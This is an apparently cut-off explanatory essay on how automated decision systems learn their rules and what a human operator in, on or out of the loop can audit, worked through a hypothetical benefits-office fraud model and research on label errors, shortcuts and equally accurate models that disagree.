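# Human-in-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop decision systems: what a supervising operator can and cannot audit

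## How decision systems learn their rules, and two meanings of "supervised"

An automated decision system is software that decides individual cases or prepares them for a person to decide. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applications, courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and welfare agencies to choose which claims to examine more closely. In many of these systems, a computer derived the decision rule from records of earlier cases, without anyone putting the rule into words. The operator is the person responsible for supervising the system in use, as distinct from the people who built it, and has to answer for that rule.

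How much of a decision system's rule an operator can check depends on where the rule came from and on what a person does when a new case arrives. People tend to confuse these two factors, partly because they use "supervised" for both.

### Written rules and learned rules

Decisions can be automated without machine learning. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes three ways of automating a decision. Government agencies often have programmers write code that applies eligibility rules already set through a policy process. Other institutions use software to imitate judgments that people used to make informally, as when a program grades essays the way human graders did. The third way is to search past records for patterns that predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay, and to base decisions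 on the prediction.

People can read a written rule, even though the rule can be bad and programmers can make mistakes when coding it. The chapter describes an automated assessment that determined whether sick people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. The form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because they were an amputee. The result was absurd, but the fault is visible on the form, and an extra question would fix it.

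A learned rule has no such line to correct. The model is a function, fitted to data, that turns an input into a score, a category or an action. The rule is whatever the model does with every possible input, including those nobody has tested. Some learned rules are short enough to print on a page. Many are longer, and to change one of those, engineers usually have to change the data or the training.

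European law distinguishes AI from other software roughly by whether its rules are learned or written by people. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act, exclude software that runs on rules "defined solely by natural persons". But programs that reason from knowledge encoded by experts can count as AI, while a forecast that simply repeats last week's average temperature does not.

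### From examples to a score

A spam filter shows how a decision system learns its rules. Its features are the properties of an email that the model takes as input. In Google's example for developers, these include the words in the text, the sender's address, the time of day, and whether the phrase "one weird trick" appears. A label is the answer that a person attached to a training example, here "spam" or "not spam". Training means fitting the model to these labeled examples. Inference is the engineers' term for using the fitted model on a case that was not in the training data.

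A simple filter gives each feature a weight. In an invented example, the model starts from −1, adds 3 if the email contains "one weird trick", and subtracts 4 if the sender is in the recipient's address book. The formula s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1. An email with the phrase from someone outside the address book has z = 2 and scores 0.88. The same email from someone in the address book has z = −2 and scores 0.12.

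The computer sets the weights itself, using labelled emails. It scores each email, compares the score with the label (1 for spam, 0 for not spam), and shifts the weights to narrow the gap. Formally, training looks for weights w that make the average (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ) small, where xᵢ holds the features of the i-th of N examples, yᵢ is its label, f is the model, and L measures how far the score is from the label. Neural networks are trained the same way but have far more weights. Hannon, Rantanen and colleagues, in *A Human Factors Engineering Education Perspective on Data Science*, put the number at up to 150 million in 2019, and the largest language models have since far exceeded that.

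In many systems, the weights stay fixed after training. Others keep adapting in use, and the European Commission points out that such a system may give different results for the same input. An operator needs to know which kind is running, because a check on an adapting system can go out of date even if nobody has modified the system.

To turn a model's score into a decision, someone has to set a threshold, the score above which the software acts. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails that score 0.99 and 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder. With a threshold of 0.95, only the first does, though the model is the same. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives (genuine messages in the spam folder) but lets more spam into the inbox. So even in a learned system,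 a human chooses this part of the rule, and it is a single number that an operator can look up and dispute.

### The teacher and the watcher

In machine learning, "supervised" means that someone supplies the right answers for the training data in advance, as a teacher might. *The New Associationism* (2026) gives the example of images labelled "cat" or "non-cat", where the labels are used to evaluate and correct the system's guesses during training. A system trained this way is "supervised" even if no human looks at it after training. "Unsupervised" means only that the training data had no labels, so the system looks for groups, outliers or other structure in the data.

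The teacher's answers can rest on fairly arbitrary conventions. Hannon and colleagues, who write as human-factors engineers, give the example of a shop that trains a recommendation system on past purchases. A person has to decide whether an item that was bought and then returned counts as a purchase, and the model learns from that decision.

In ordinary speech, "supervised" means that somebody is watching. Tesla sells its driver-assistance software in the United States as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026). The supervisor is the driver, who must watch the road (Osmonbekov, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, 2026) and is responsible for the car at all times (TechSpot, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, 2026). *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally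 be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) uses "unsupervised" for cars operating fully autonomously. The American military uses "supervised" the same way. In the Pentagon directive covered in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), an "operator-supervised" weapon is one that an operator can override after switching it on. None of these uses refers to whether the training data had labels.

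### Why people pair the two

The two meanings of "supervised" are commonly thought to go together. On this view, systems that learned from hand-labelled data keep a human in the loop, so no decision takes effect without a person's contribution. Systems that find their own patterns leave the human out, and nobody can intervene in an individual case. The software company Visiativ, in *Définition Supervised learning / Unsupervised learning*, says that a person validates what a supervised system proposes before anyone implements it, and that an unsupervised system needs no such validation. IBM's *Supervised versus unsupervised learning* makes a milder claim, that unsupervised learning is called "unsupervised" because it needs no human intervention.

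Labelling takes people, often experts, and leaves an answer key that they can later compare with the system's output. Unsupervised learning leaves no such key. *Training binary neural networks without floating point precision* (2023) describes unsupervised learning as the more "hands-off" approach and concludes that its explainability deserves special attention because less human monitoring goes into it. That seems right, and it makes the operator's job harder in at least one respect. But how a system was trained does not determine whether anyone reviews its output afterwards. People labelled the emails used to train the spam filter, for example, but the filter moves new ones without anyone's approval.

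Conversely, systems trained without labels often have people checking their output. IBM's page gives the example of a model that might find which products online shoppers buy together. An analyst still has to judge whether it makes sense to recommend baby clothes with an order of diapers, applesauce and sippy cups. *The future of human-AI collaboration* (2021) notes more generally that supervised learning needs people to create the training data and debug the model, while unsupervised learning needs them to make sense of the resulting clusters.

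People also influence the training itself. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that image models trained without labels still absorb a good deal of human supervision through the choice of data. An image search for "cup" returns mostly cups with the handle on the right, and a search for "tiger" returns animals in standard poses in the middle of the frame. Photographers composed those pictures and somebody collected them, so a model trained on them picks up human preferences that no one recorded as labels. Lao allows that some useful regularities come from geometry or motion rather than human taste. The evidence concerns photographs, but office records are probably no more neutral, because someone designed the form and the model never receives facts that the form has no box for.

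### Two questions, four combinations

Who shaped the rule and who decides the case are separate questions, and the answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other. The first concerns what the European Commission calls the building phase of a system, and the second concerns the use phase. The Commission's guidelines treat autonomy as a matter of how a system interacts with its surroundings, regardless of the technique its developers chose. A recommendation can therefore become a decision without any change to the model. In the guidelines' example, recruitment software that suggests a candidate for a manager to evaluate produces a recommendation, but "if these recommendations are automatically applied, they become decisions."

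Each answer to one question can go with each answer to the other:

| | A person decides the case | No person decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | A judge reads a risk score and then rules | A spam filter moves a message to the spam folder |
| Trained without labels | An analyst reviews transactions that the system marked as unusual | The system blocks unusual transactions automatically |

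The judge's case shows why having a person make the decision does not by itself make the rule inspectable. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) discusses the dispute over COMPAS, a tool whose score assists American judges, and traces the problem to "hidden" assumptions behind the score, which critics regard as racially discriminatory. The judge sees the score and the defendant but not these assumptions.

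Fraud detection can fall in any of the four cells. A bank that has past transactions marked "fraud" or "not fraud" can train a model on those labels, while a bank without them can look for transactions that differ from the rest. Either bank can hand the result to an analyst or let the software block the payment.

Real systems can fall between the categories in both rows of the table. A person may watch the system and step in, as the Tesla driver does, rather than approve each case or stay out entirely. Training can also combine the two methods. IBM gives the example of a radiologist who labels only a small part of a collection of scans, and the makers of large language models use unlabelled text and then human answers.

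### A benefits office

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year, has the staff for 500 fraud inquiries, and uses a model to pick which claims to investigate. The model's features, taken from the claim form and the office's own files, are declared income, household size, changes of address in the past two years, and the gap between declared income and what an employer reported. The labels come from 3,000 claims from earlier years, each of which an investigator examined and marked "fraud" or "not fraud". The model gives every new claim a score between 0 and 1. The office sets the threshold for an inquiry at 0.8 only because about 500 claims a year score higher than that. A threshold of 0.6 would produce 1,200 inquiries, more than twice as many as the staff could carry out.

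The decision at issue is whether to open an inquiry, which is less serious than a finding of fraud but still serious for a claimant whose payments stop in the meantime. In one arrangement, a caseworker reads the file for each high-scoring claim and decides whether to open an inquiry. In another, the software opens the inquiry and suspends payment as soon as the score passes 0.8. An investigator works on the case weeks later, after the decision to open it has taken effect without anyone's judgment. The office could switch from the first arrangement to the second in an afternoon without changing the model, its weights or the threshold.

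The office could also fit a model to unlabelled claims, without using the 3,000 labels. The model would rank new claims by how unusual they are, and the 500 most unusual would go to inquiry. An unusual claim may come from a fraudster, or from a grandmother who has taken in four children. The office would still have to decide whether a caseworker looks at the file before the payments stop.

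## In, on and out of the loop: where a person stands when a case is decided

People usually describe the caseworker in a system like the benefits office's as in, on or out of "the loop", the cycle in which the system takes in a case, produces a decision and acts on it. Regulators, engineers and armed forces use these phrases but define the loop differently, so the same system can get different labels.

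### Singapore's three positions

Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), defined the three positions in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a voluntary guide for companies. A human is in the loop if the AI only recommends and no decision takes effect until a person acts. A doctor, for example, may use AI to find possible diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition but makes the final diagnosis. PDPC adds that the system has to give the doctor enough information for an informed decision, such as which factors it used and how much weight each one had. A risk score alone would not seem to meet this requirement.

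A human is out of the loop if the system has full control and nobody can override it. PDPC's examples are a shop's product recommendations and an airline schedule that software optimises from a demand forecast. A human "over the loop" (or on the loop) is between in and out of the loop. They monitor the system, can take over when something unexpected happens, and can adjust its parameters while it runs. PDPC's example is satellite navigation, where a driver who runs into congestion can change the settings mid-trip. This example is strange because the car follows the suggested route only if the driver steers it that way, which sounds more like being in the loop.

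PDPC suggests that a company choose a position by asking how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be and how probable it is. Rating each as high or low gives a matrix of four cells. PDPC's worked example is an easy case, an online shop that recommends food. A bad suggestion does little harm because the customer decides whether to buy, so the shop can leave people out of the loop even if bad suggestions are common. PDPC's leaflet *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* reduces the matrix to a single line, from "out of the loop" at low harm to "in the loop" at high harm.

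PDPC also tells companies to consider whether the harm is reversible and whether a person could feasibly take part. These considerations can conflict with the matrix. A driverless car can kill someone, which is a reason to keep a human in the loop, but PDPC calls that impractical. For safety-critical systems, it recommends that a person be able to take control or, if that isn't possible, that the system be able to shut down safely.

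Grab, a Singaporean company whose app matches passengers with drivers, left people out of the loop because it was not feasible for them to check each match. The company makes over 5,000 matches a minute. If a person needed ten seconds to check one, Grab would need more than 800 people checking at any given moment. It also judged that a poor match does little or no harm to life. Grab still reviewed the model continuously.

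### "In the loop" during training

Machine-learning researchers often say a person is "in the loop" when that person helps build the model. The person may label training examples, or label the ones a learning program selects because its predictions about them are least certain. Holzinger (2016) uses the phrase more narrowly in *Interactive machine learning for health informatics*. He counts ordinary training on hand-labelled data as automatic, and reserves "human-in-the-loop" for people who interact with the algorithm while it learns. In one of his examples, a program sorts data into groups, and a user has it split or merge groups until satisfied with the result.

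By this usage, a bank could call its fraud model "human-in-the-loop" because analysts helped train it, even if the model blocks payments with nobody watching.

### The gate and the switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Kevin Baum and Johann Laux propose to define a person's role in a decision process by cause and effect instead of by the picture of a loop. On their account, a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. They compare this role to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces an output when nobody outside it steps in, but the person can intervene to prevent, modify or override that output. They compare this role to a switch.

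The definitions can be applied to a given process and output by supposing that the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is in the loop. If a decision comes out anyway, the person is on the loop if they could have stopped or changed it, and out of the loop if they couldn't.

In the benefits office, the model flags about 500 claims a year, or roughly ten a week. Suppose the only caseworker is ill for two weeks. If each inquiry needs the caseworker's approval, about twenty files pile up and nobody's payments stop. If inquiries open automatically unless the caseworker objects within a day, about twenty claimants lose their payments without anyone having read their files.

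An older and influential scale describes such arrangements in ten levels, from full human control to full automation. Sheridan and Verplank introduced it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) by separating the stages of a task, such as gathering information and choosing an action, so that each can have its own level. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it carries out the suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

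Baum and Laux point out that the step from level 5 to level 6 changes the person's role in kind, from gate to switch, although on the ladder it looks like another small increase in the machine's authority. At level 5 the machine acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects, so the step changes what happens to every case that nobody gets round to. The other steps between levels 1 and 10 may be only differences of degree.

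The same step appears in other scales. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, lists five levels of control over weapons. At the third, a human must approve the target before an attack, and at the fourth, the human has a restricted time to veto it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks) by the user's role, the last two being "approver" and "observer". They stress that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of its capability.

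Requiring an operator's approval doesn't always protect people better than letting the operator object, however. A caseworker with a week to object to each inquiry may catch more mistakes than one who has to approve fifty in a morning. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues more broadly that Sheridan's levels make every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. Surgical robots are a counterexample, since the automation lets surgeons make more precise cuts. He quotes Sheridan's remark, from 2000, that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

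### Stepping in before, during or after

Baum and Laux divide the on-the-loop role by when the person can act. In the synchronous form, the person watches the system at work and can step in at once. Supervision counts as synchronous if the person can act before the decision takes effect, however long that takes. If the benefits office held the week's inquiries until a supervisor reviewed them on Friday, then released those the supervisor had not struck out, the supervision would still be synchronous.

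In the asynchronous form, the person reviews logs or audits after cases are decided and changes how the system behaves from then on. A supervisor who reads last month's log and raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 prevents some of next month's claimants from losing their payments. The change doesn't help people whose payments stopped last month unless somebody also reopens their cases.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, studied asynchronous supervision at a university for three months. Eight tutors read anonymised chats between an AI study assistant and 159 statistics students, and each gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the feedback's quality before it affected students, so it went into the system only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference. Their doubt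 seems reasonable, and it also raises a problem for the label, because Baum and Laux's definition requires that the person be able to change the process, and for most of the term the tutors could do little more than read and comment.

In the anticipatory form, the person sets limits before the system runs and watches none of the decisions. Baum and Laux add three conditions to distinguish this from ordinary product design. The system must already be in service, the person must set the limits for a particular use of it, and the person must be able to revise them after seeing how it behaves, because a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life counts as design.

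Only the synchronous form lets a person change the outcome of the case at hand. Baum and Laux acknowledge this but still count the other two forms as being on the loop because they affect the process as a whole. PDPC's definition of "out of the loop" depends on whether anyone can override the execution of a decision, so a person who only reads logs or sets limits could easily count as out of the loop.

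### Brakes, missiles and signatures

An emergency braking system acts too fast for the driver to stop it. Shneiderman groups anti-lock brakes and airbags with such devices, which leave no time for human intervention and so need very careful design and testing, as well as monitoring once they are in wide use. Baum and Laux would say the driver is on the loop, in the anticipatory form, if the driver can adjust how close an obstacle has to be before the car brakes, and out of the loop if the factory fixed that distance permanently. The on-the-loop label fairly describes the braking system over a year of driving, but it could mislead a court or an insurer asking about one collision, because a driver who chose the setting in March could do nothing about the car's reaction in June.

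With missiles, it can be hard to say where the decision ends. The British military-ethics guide *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?* discusses the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and launches the missile. The missile then flies to a chosen volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates how to hit it. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch but out of the loop for the guidance that follows. An air force could truthfully describe the pilot either way, but either description alone would mislead a reader about the weapon.

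If the caseworker has to sign off every inquiry and signs all 500 that come up in a year, Baum and Laux still count this as being in the loop, because no inquiry opens without the signature. But they don't count it as oversight, which they say requires a person who is prepared and positioned to monitor the system and step in when necessary, so as to reduce its risks substantially. On their account, someone who monitors the system without having to approve each inquiry may protect claimants better than a caseworker who has to sign them all.

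The number of refusals doesn't show whether the caseworker is reading the files, because a careful caseworker would also sign all 500 if every claim deserved an inquiry. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, advises companies to track how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. It treats a low rejection rate or a short response time as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. An average of three seconds per file would be strong evidence that the caseworker isn't reading them. It is also hard to tell whether a watcher who never intervenes is paying attention, since an attentive watcher with nothing to correct leaves the same record as one who has fallen asleep.

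Grab's matching system gets two labels because it involves two processes. Nobody can step in when the system matches a passenger with a driver, so PDPC's label "out of the loop" is right for that decision. But Grab also reviews the model continuously. If the reviewers can change how it makes later matches, they are arguably on the loop in Baum and Laux's asynchronous form. Both labels can be accurate, so a company could honestly pick whichever sounds better.

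The label therefore means little without the process and stage it applies to. PDPC's guide gives the example of Suade Labs, whose software helps banks comply with regulations. The firm keeps a human in the loop for the software's results, where a mistake could be expensive, and over the loop for tuning the model, where some customers prefer more false alarms and others more misses. IMDA similarly describes agents that need the user's approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. The user may only observe the other steps.

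The benefits office could create the same mixture. Suppose it let the software open inquiries for the 500 claims that score above 0.8, and sent the 700 that score between 0.6 and 0.8 to a caseworker for a decision. It could then say it had a human in the loop, but this would be true only of the borderline claims and not of those the model rated most suspicious.

### What each position lets a person see

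A person's position also limits what they can learn about the system. In the benefits office, the possibilities look like this:

| Position | What the person sees | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | One flagged claim at a time, before payments stop | The decision on that claim |
| On the loop, synchronous | Flagged claims as they come in, as far as time allows | The decision, if they object in time |
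| On the loop, asynchronous | Many past decisions side by side, perhaps with the investigators' findings | Later decisions |
| On the loop, anticipatory | The settings, and how earlier settings worked out | Later decisions |
| Out of the loop | Nothing when the system decides | Nothing |

The caseworker in the loop gets the closest look at each claim but sees only the 500 that the model flagged. They may notice an innocent explanation for a claim that looks suspicious, but they cannot notice a fraudster among the other 9,500. They may also miss a pattern across files. If the model flags nearly everyone who has moved house twice, a caseworker reading ten files a week may not notice, while anybody who sorted a log of all 10,000 claims by changes of address would see it.

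Even the full log records only how the model handled the claims people made. A person can read every entry and still not know how the model would treat a kind of household that has never applied.

How a person reads a file also depends on how independent their judgment is. Baum and Laux call the relationship between person and system complementary if the person could in principle have reached the same judgment without the system. Their example is a judge who weighs a risk score alongside the law and their own knowledge of the case. The relationship is hybrid if the system has shaped how the person thinks. A hospital doctor who has worked with an early-warning system for years may come to recognise danger in the patterns it picks out, even when overriding one of its alerts. Something similar could happen to a caseworker who for years has seen only the claims the model flagged. If most of those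 claims involve a recent change of address, the caseworker may start to find such changes suspicious, and then agree with the model for a reason learned from it.

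## Hand-labelled training: what the labels settle and what they leave open

A caseworker who has come to judge claims as the model does can still consult the labels, which investigators wrote before the model existed. In the benefits office, these are the 3,000 findings of "fraud" or "not fraud" on earlier claims. They are the closest thing a label-trained system has to a written statement of what people wanted from it. How much an operator can learn from them about the model's rule depends on how training uses them.

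### Fitting a model to its labels

Like the spam filter, the office's model gets its weights from training, which makes the average error on the labelled examples as small as possible. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, gives the standard formula:

θ* = arg min over θ of (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

This is the spam filter's formula, with θ standing for the weights and ℓ for the loss, the gap between score and label. "Arg min" means the setting of θ with the lowest average loss. No computer can try every setting, so training stops when the average loss is low enough.

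A common loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. If an investigator marked a claim as fraud, the loss is about 0.1 when the model gave fraud a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gave 0.1.

The formula has no term for unlabelled claims or for the investigator's reasons. Even if an investigator wrote two pages on why a claim was fraudulent, training uses only the one-word verdict and the claim's features. Engineers often add a penalty for large weights, which favours simpler rules but adds no information about fraud.

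### What the operator gets from the labels

The labels give the operator a standard to judge the model against. The office can state what its investigators counted as fraud, for example whether reporting a new job six weeks late was enough, and anyone who disagrees can dispute the definition. If the office kept the investigator's name with each label, the operator can also ask the investigator about a particular file and check whether one investigator finds fraud twice as often as the others.

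The office can also use the labels to calculate an error rate. It can keep 600 of the 3,000 claims out of training and compare the model's answers on them with the investigators'. If they differ on 24 claims, the error rate in this held-out test is 4%. The error rate is harder to calculate once the system is in use because, as Solozobov (2026) points out in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, the true outcome of a decision may arrive months later or never.

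These are real advantages, and the operator of a system trained without labels mostly lacks them, but they concern only the data and the results. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, Strandburg compares a learned model with a regulation, which officials can read in advance while imagining how it might go wrong. She argues that when a model is too complex to read, officials should still examine the training data, features, outcome variable and test results, but that doing so is "not equivalent to scrutinizing the logic of the rule."

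### Two rules that fit every label

Suppose the office gives its model two more features: whether the claimant filed online and whether an employer confirmed the stated income. Investigators marked 300 of the 3,000 claims as fraud, all of which were filed online without an employer's confirmation. The other 2,700 were all filed on paper with a confirmation. This example is simpler than real files would be, to make the problem easy to see.

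The rules "flag online claims" and "flag claims without confirmation" both agree with all 3,000 labels. If someone files online and the employer confirms the income, only the first rule flags the claim. The labels don't show which rule is right, because no investigator has examined such a claim.

The same thing happens in the arithmetic of training. Here are three possible settings of a simple weighted model like the spam filter, each starting from −4:

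| Weights | Online, unconfirmed (labelled fraud) | Paper, confirmed (labelled not fraud) | Online, confirmed (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 8 if online | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Add 8 if unconfirmed | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Add 4 for each | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

All three have an average loss of 0.018 on the labelled claims, so the fitting formula ranks them equally. At the office's threshold of 0.8, only the first would open an inquiry into the new claim.

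Which setting the computer ends up with depends on factors unrelated to fraud, such as the training method and starting weights. Models also don't necessarily rely equally on similar features. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) tested data in which one feature nearly copied another, and found that fitted models relied mainly on one of the two. With one popular method, which combines many decision trees, the copy was inactive in 72% of cases. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) describes related work on "gradient starvation", in which learning one predictive feature inhibits the learning of another.

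The operator can't tell from a held-out test which rule the model learned. The 600 claims the office kept back come from the same 3,000, so none of them is both online and confirmed, and all three models score 600 out of 600. Keeping back more claims from the same source wouldn't help.

This can happen with real data too. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a 2020 study of two credit-scoring models that gave identical predictions for every person in the data. Gender influenced one model's decisions, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. A lender that compared only their predictions could not have told them apart, though one might well be illegal to use.

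Different causes can produce the same records. In a 2020 comment reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus note that a dataset alone is usually not enough to identify the causal model that produced it, and they recommend also using experiments and expert knowledge. In the office, an experienced investigator would probably say at once that a missing confirmation matters more than the form being online, but the training data has no field for recording that.

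### Wrong and disputed labels

The example assumed that every label was right. Most measurements of label error rates come from image collections, where researchers can look at the pictures again. The best-studied collection is ImageNet, whose validation set has 50,000 photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used datasets, then had crowd workers check the flagged items. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten datasets, and at least 6% in ImageNet.

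Those were lower bounds, and newer counts are higher. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 images and estimated that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images needed more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The team had planned to settle the instructions in advance, but had to revise them repeatedly as questions came up, such as whether a toy gun is a gun. Fraud investigators presumably face such questions too.

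It isn't even clear how many labels are wrong. Using this relabelling and one from 2020, Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, got error rates of 11.1% and 15.7%. The two relabellings agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. Guo also found that 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels all got the same 1,892 images "wrong". Of those images with a clear annotation, 61% had a wrong label. So when an operator reviews the images that a good model persistently gets "wrong", most of the errors may be in the labels.

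A model can also learn labelling mistakes. Northcutt's team found that on mislabelled images, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. A test that uses the original labels counts those wrong answers as correct.

Labellers also miss things. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four collections of street and everyday scenes and found 60% more objects in one and 40% more in another. Much of the increase came from small or half-hidden objects and from areas the original annotators had deliberately skipped. When they counted only larger objects with a confident label, the missing objects were 2% to 7% of the original total. In the benefits office, an investigator makes the same kind of error by overlooking a forged payslip and writing "not fraud". The model then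 learns to treat similar claims as legitimate.

Having several people judge each case helps less than one might hope. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), annotators looked for factual errors in chatbot answers to medical questions. On 1,741 passages judged by at least two people, everyone agreed 77% of the time, but they agreed that there was an error in only six passages. Medical experts and fact-checkers then reviewed 834 suspicious passages and found errors in most of them. Their judgments didn't settle every case either. Pairs of medical experts disagreed on 19% of the passages they both judged, and pairs of fact-checkers disagreed on 33%. These rates would probably be lower on a random sample, since the passages were already under suspicion.

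Dataset builders have traditionally treated disagreement between annotators as noise and removed it, for instance by majority vote. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes how researchers came to question this practice, because cases can be ambiguous and annotators' beliefs can affect what they find offensive. Recent evidence supports these doubts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts on which annotators split between "hateful" and "offensive", and compared the words each annotator had highlighted to justify their label. On a scale where 1 means identical highlighting, pairs who chose different labels averaged 0.586 and pairs who chose the same label averaged 0.568. Annotators who disagreed therefore seem to have noticed the same words but applied different thresholds for what counts as hateful. The case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) likewise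 found that disagreement reflected stable tendencies of individual annotators rather than random error.

For the office, a consistent tendency in an investigator's judgments is worse than a random one. If the strictest investigator handled most of the online claims, the model may learn that person's strictness as a fact about online claims. The operator can detect this only if the office recorded who judged each claim, and such details are easily lost. Lao cites a dataset with the labels "edible" and "poisonous", in which nobody can now tell which items were originally of unknown edibility.

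### Labels that stand for something else

A label can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. A well-known example is an algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the label was the cost of their care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The health system had spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care. Among patients classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

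An operator who checked this model's error rate by race would have found little wrong. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the classifiers predicted cost equally well for both groups. The fault was the choice of cost as the label. That later study compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as candidate labels in a sample of 1,024 patients. Such a comparison takes little work, but somebody has to suspect the label, and the records have to contain an alternative.

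The benefits office's label is also a proxy. It records that an investigator concluded there was fraud, and investigators conclude this more often where they look harder. In a similar example from Strandburg, a judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit a serious crime before trial, but the available data may record arrests for any crime.

For some cases the right label is unknowable. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied 2,676 patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 1,650 of them, so nobody can know whether those patients would have recovered. The researchers filled in the missing labels in ten defensible ways, some based on the doctors' past decisions and others on estimates from a panel of 38 experts, and trained a model on each version. The ten models did about equally well on patients whose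 outcome was known. But for 19.6% of the test patients whose outcome was unknown, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance above 10%.

This is the two-rules problem with lives at stake, and a test on the known cases can't resolve it. Lenders face a version of it because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. The benefits office is better placed because it could still send an investigator to check claims that nobody found suspicious at the time.

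### Shortcuts

In the office's example, "online" may be a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a stricter definition: during training, the feature carries information about the answer that the relevant features lack, and in use it carries none. "Online" does not meet this definition, because even in the training data it adds no information beyond whether a confirmation is missing, but the model may still rely on it.

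An operator can search labelled data for suspicious patterns, since it is easy to list every feature that correlates with the label "fraud". But *UNMASK* distinguishes the correlations in the data from those a trained model uses, which may be only some of them. The operator therefore has to experiment on the model itself to find out which of the listed features matter.

Even experiments may not show which feature a model relies on. In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026), researchers suspected that their model predicted mosaic virus whenever a picture contained a large, leaf-shaped green area. They measured the green area in over 5,000 images. The model predicted the virus in 6.5% of the images with the least green, about half of those with a moderate amount, and 30.4% of those with the most. The overall correlation was close to zero. The researchers withdrew their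 explanation and reported that they still didn't know which feature the model used, although they had the images, the labels and the model, which is more than most operators have. Shortcuts can also arise in models trained without labels.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

The three settings in the office's table are a small example of the Rashomon effect, in which many models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named it in 2001 after Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Underspecification means that the data and the training procedure don't single out one model, and predictive multiplicity means that the equally good models give different answers for the same individual. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), earlier work found such conflicts to be most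 pronounced near the decision boundary, where a small change in score can change the decision, and to fall disproportionately on people from minority groups.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how large the effect can be in medical imaging. They trained 1,500 models on CT scans, blood-cell images, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and X-rays, with 50 models for each combination of dataset and network design. The models in each group of 50 differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, all but two of 1,000 models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best model in their group.

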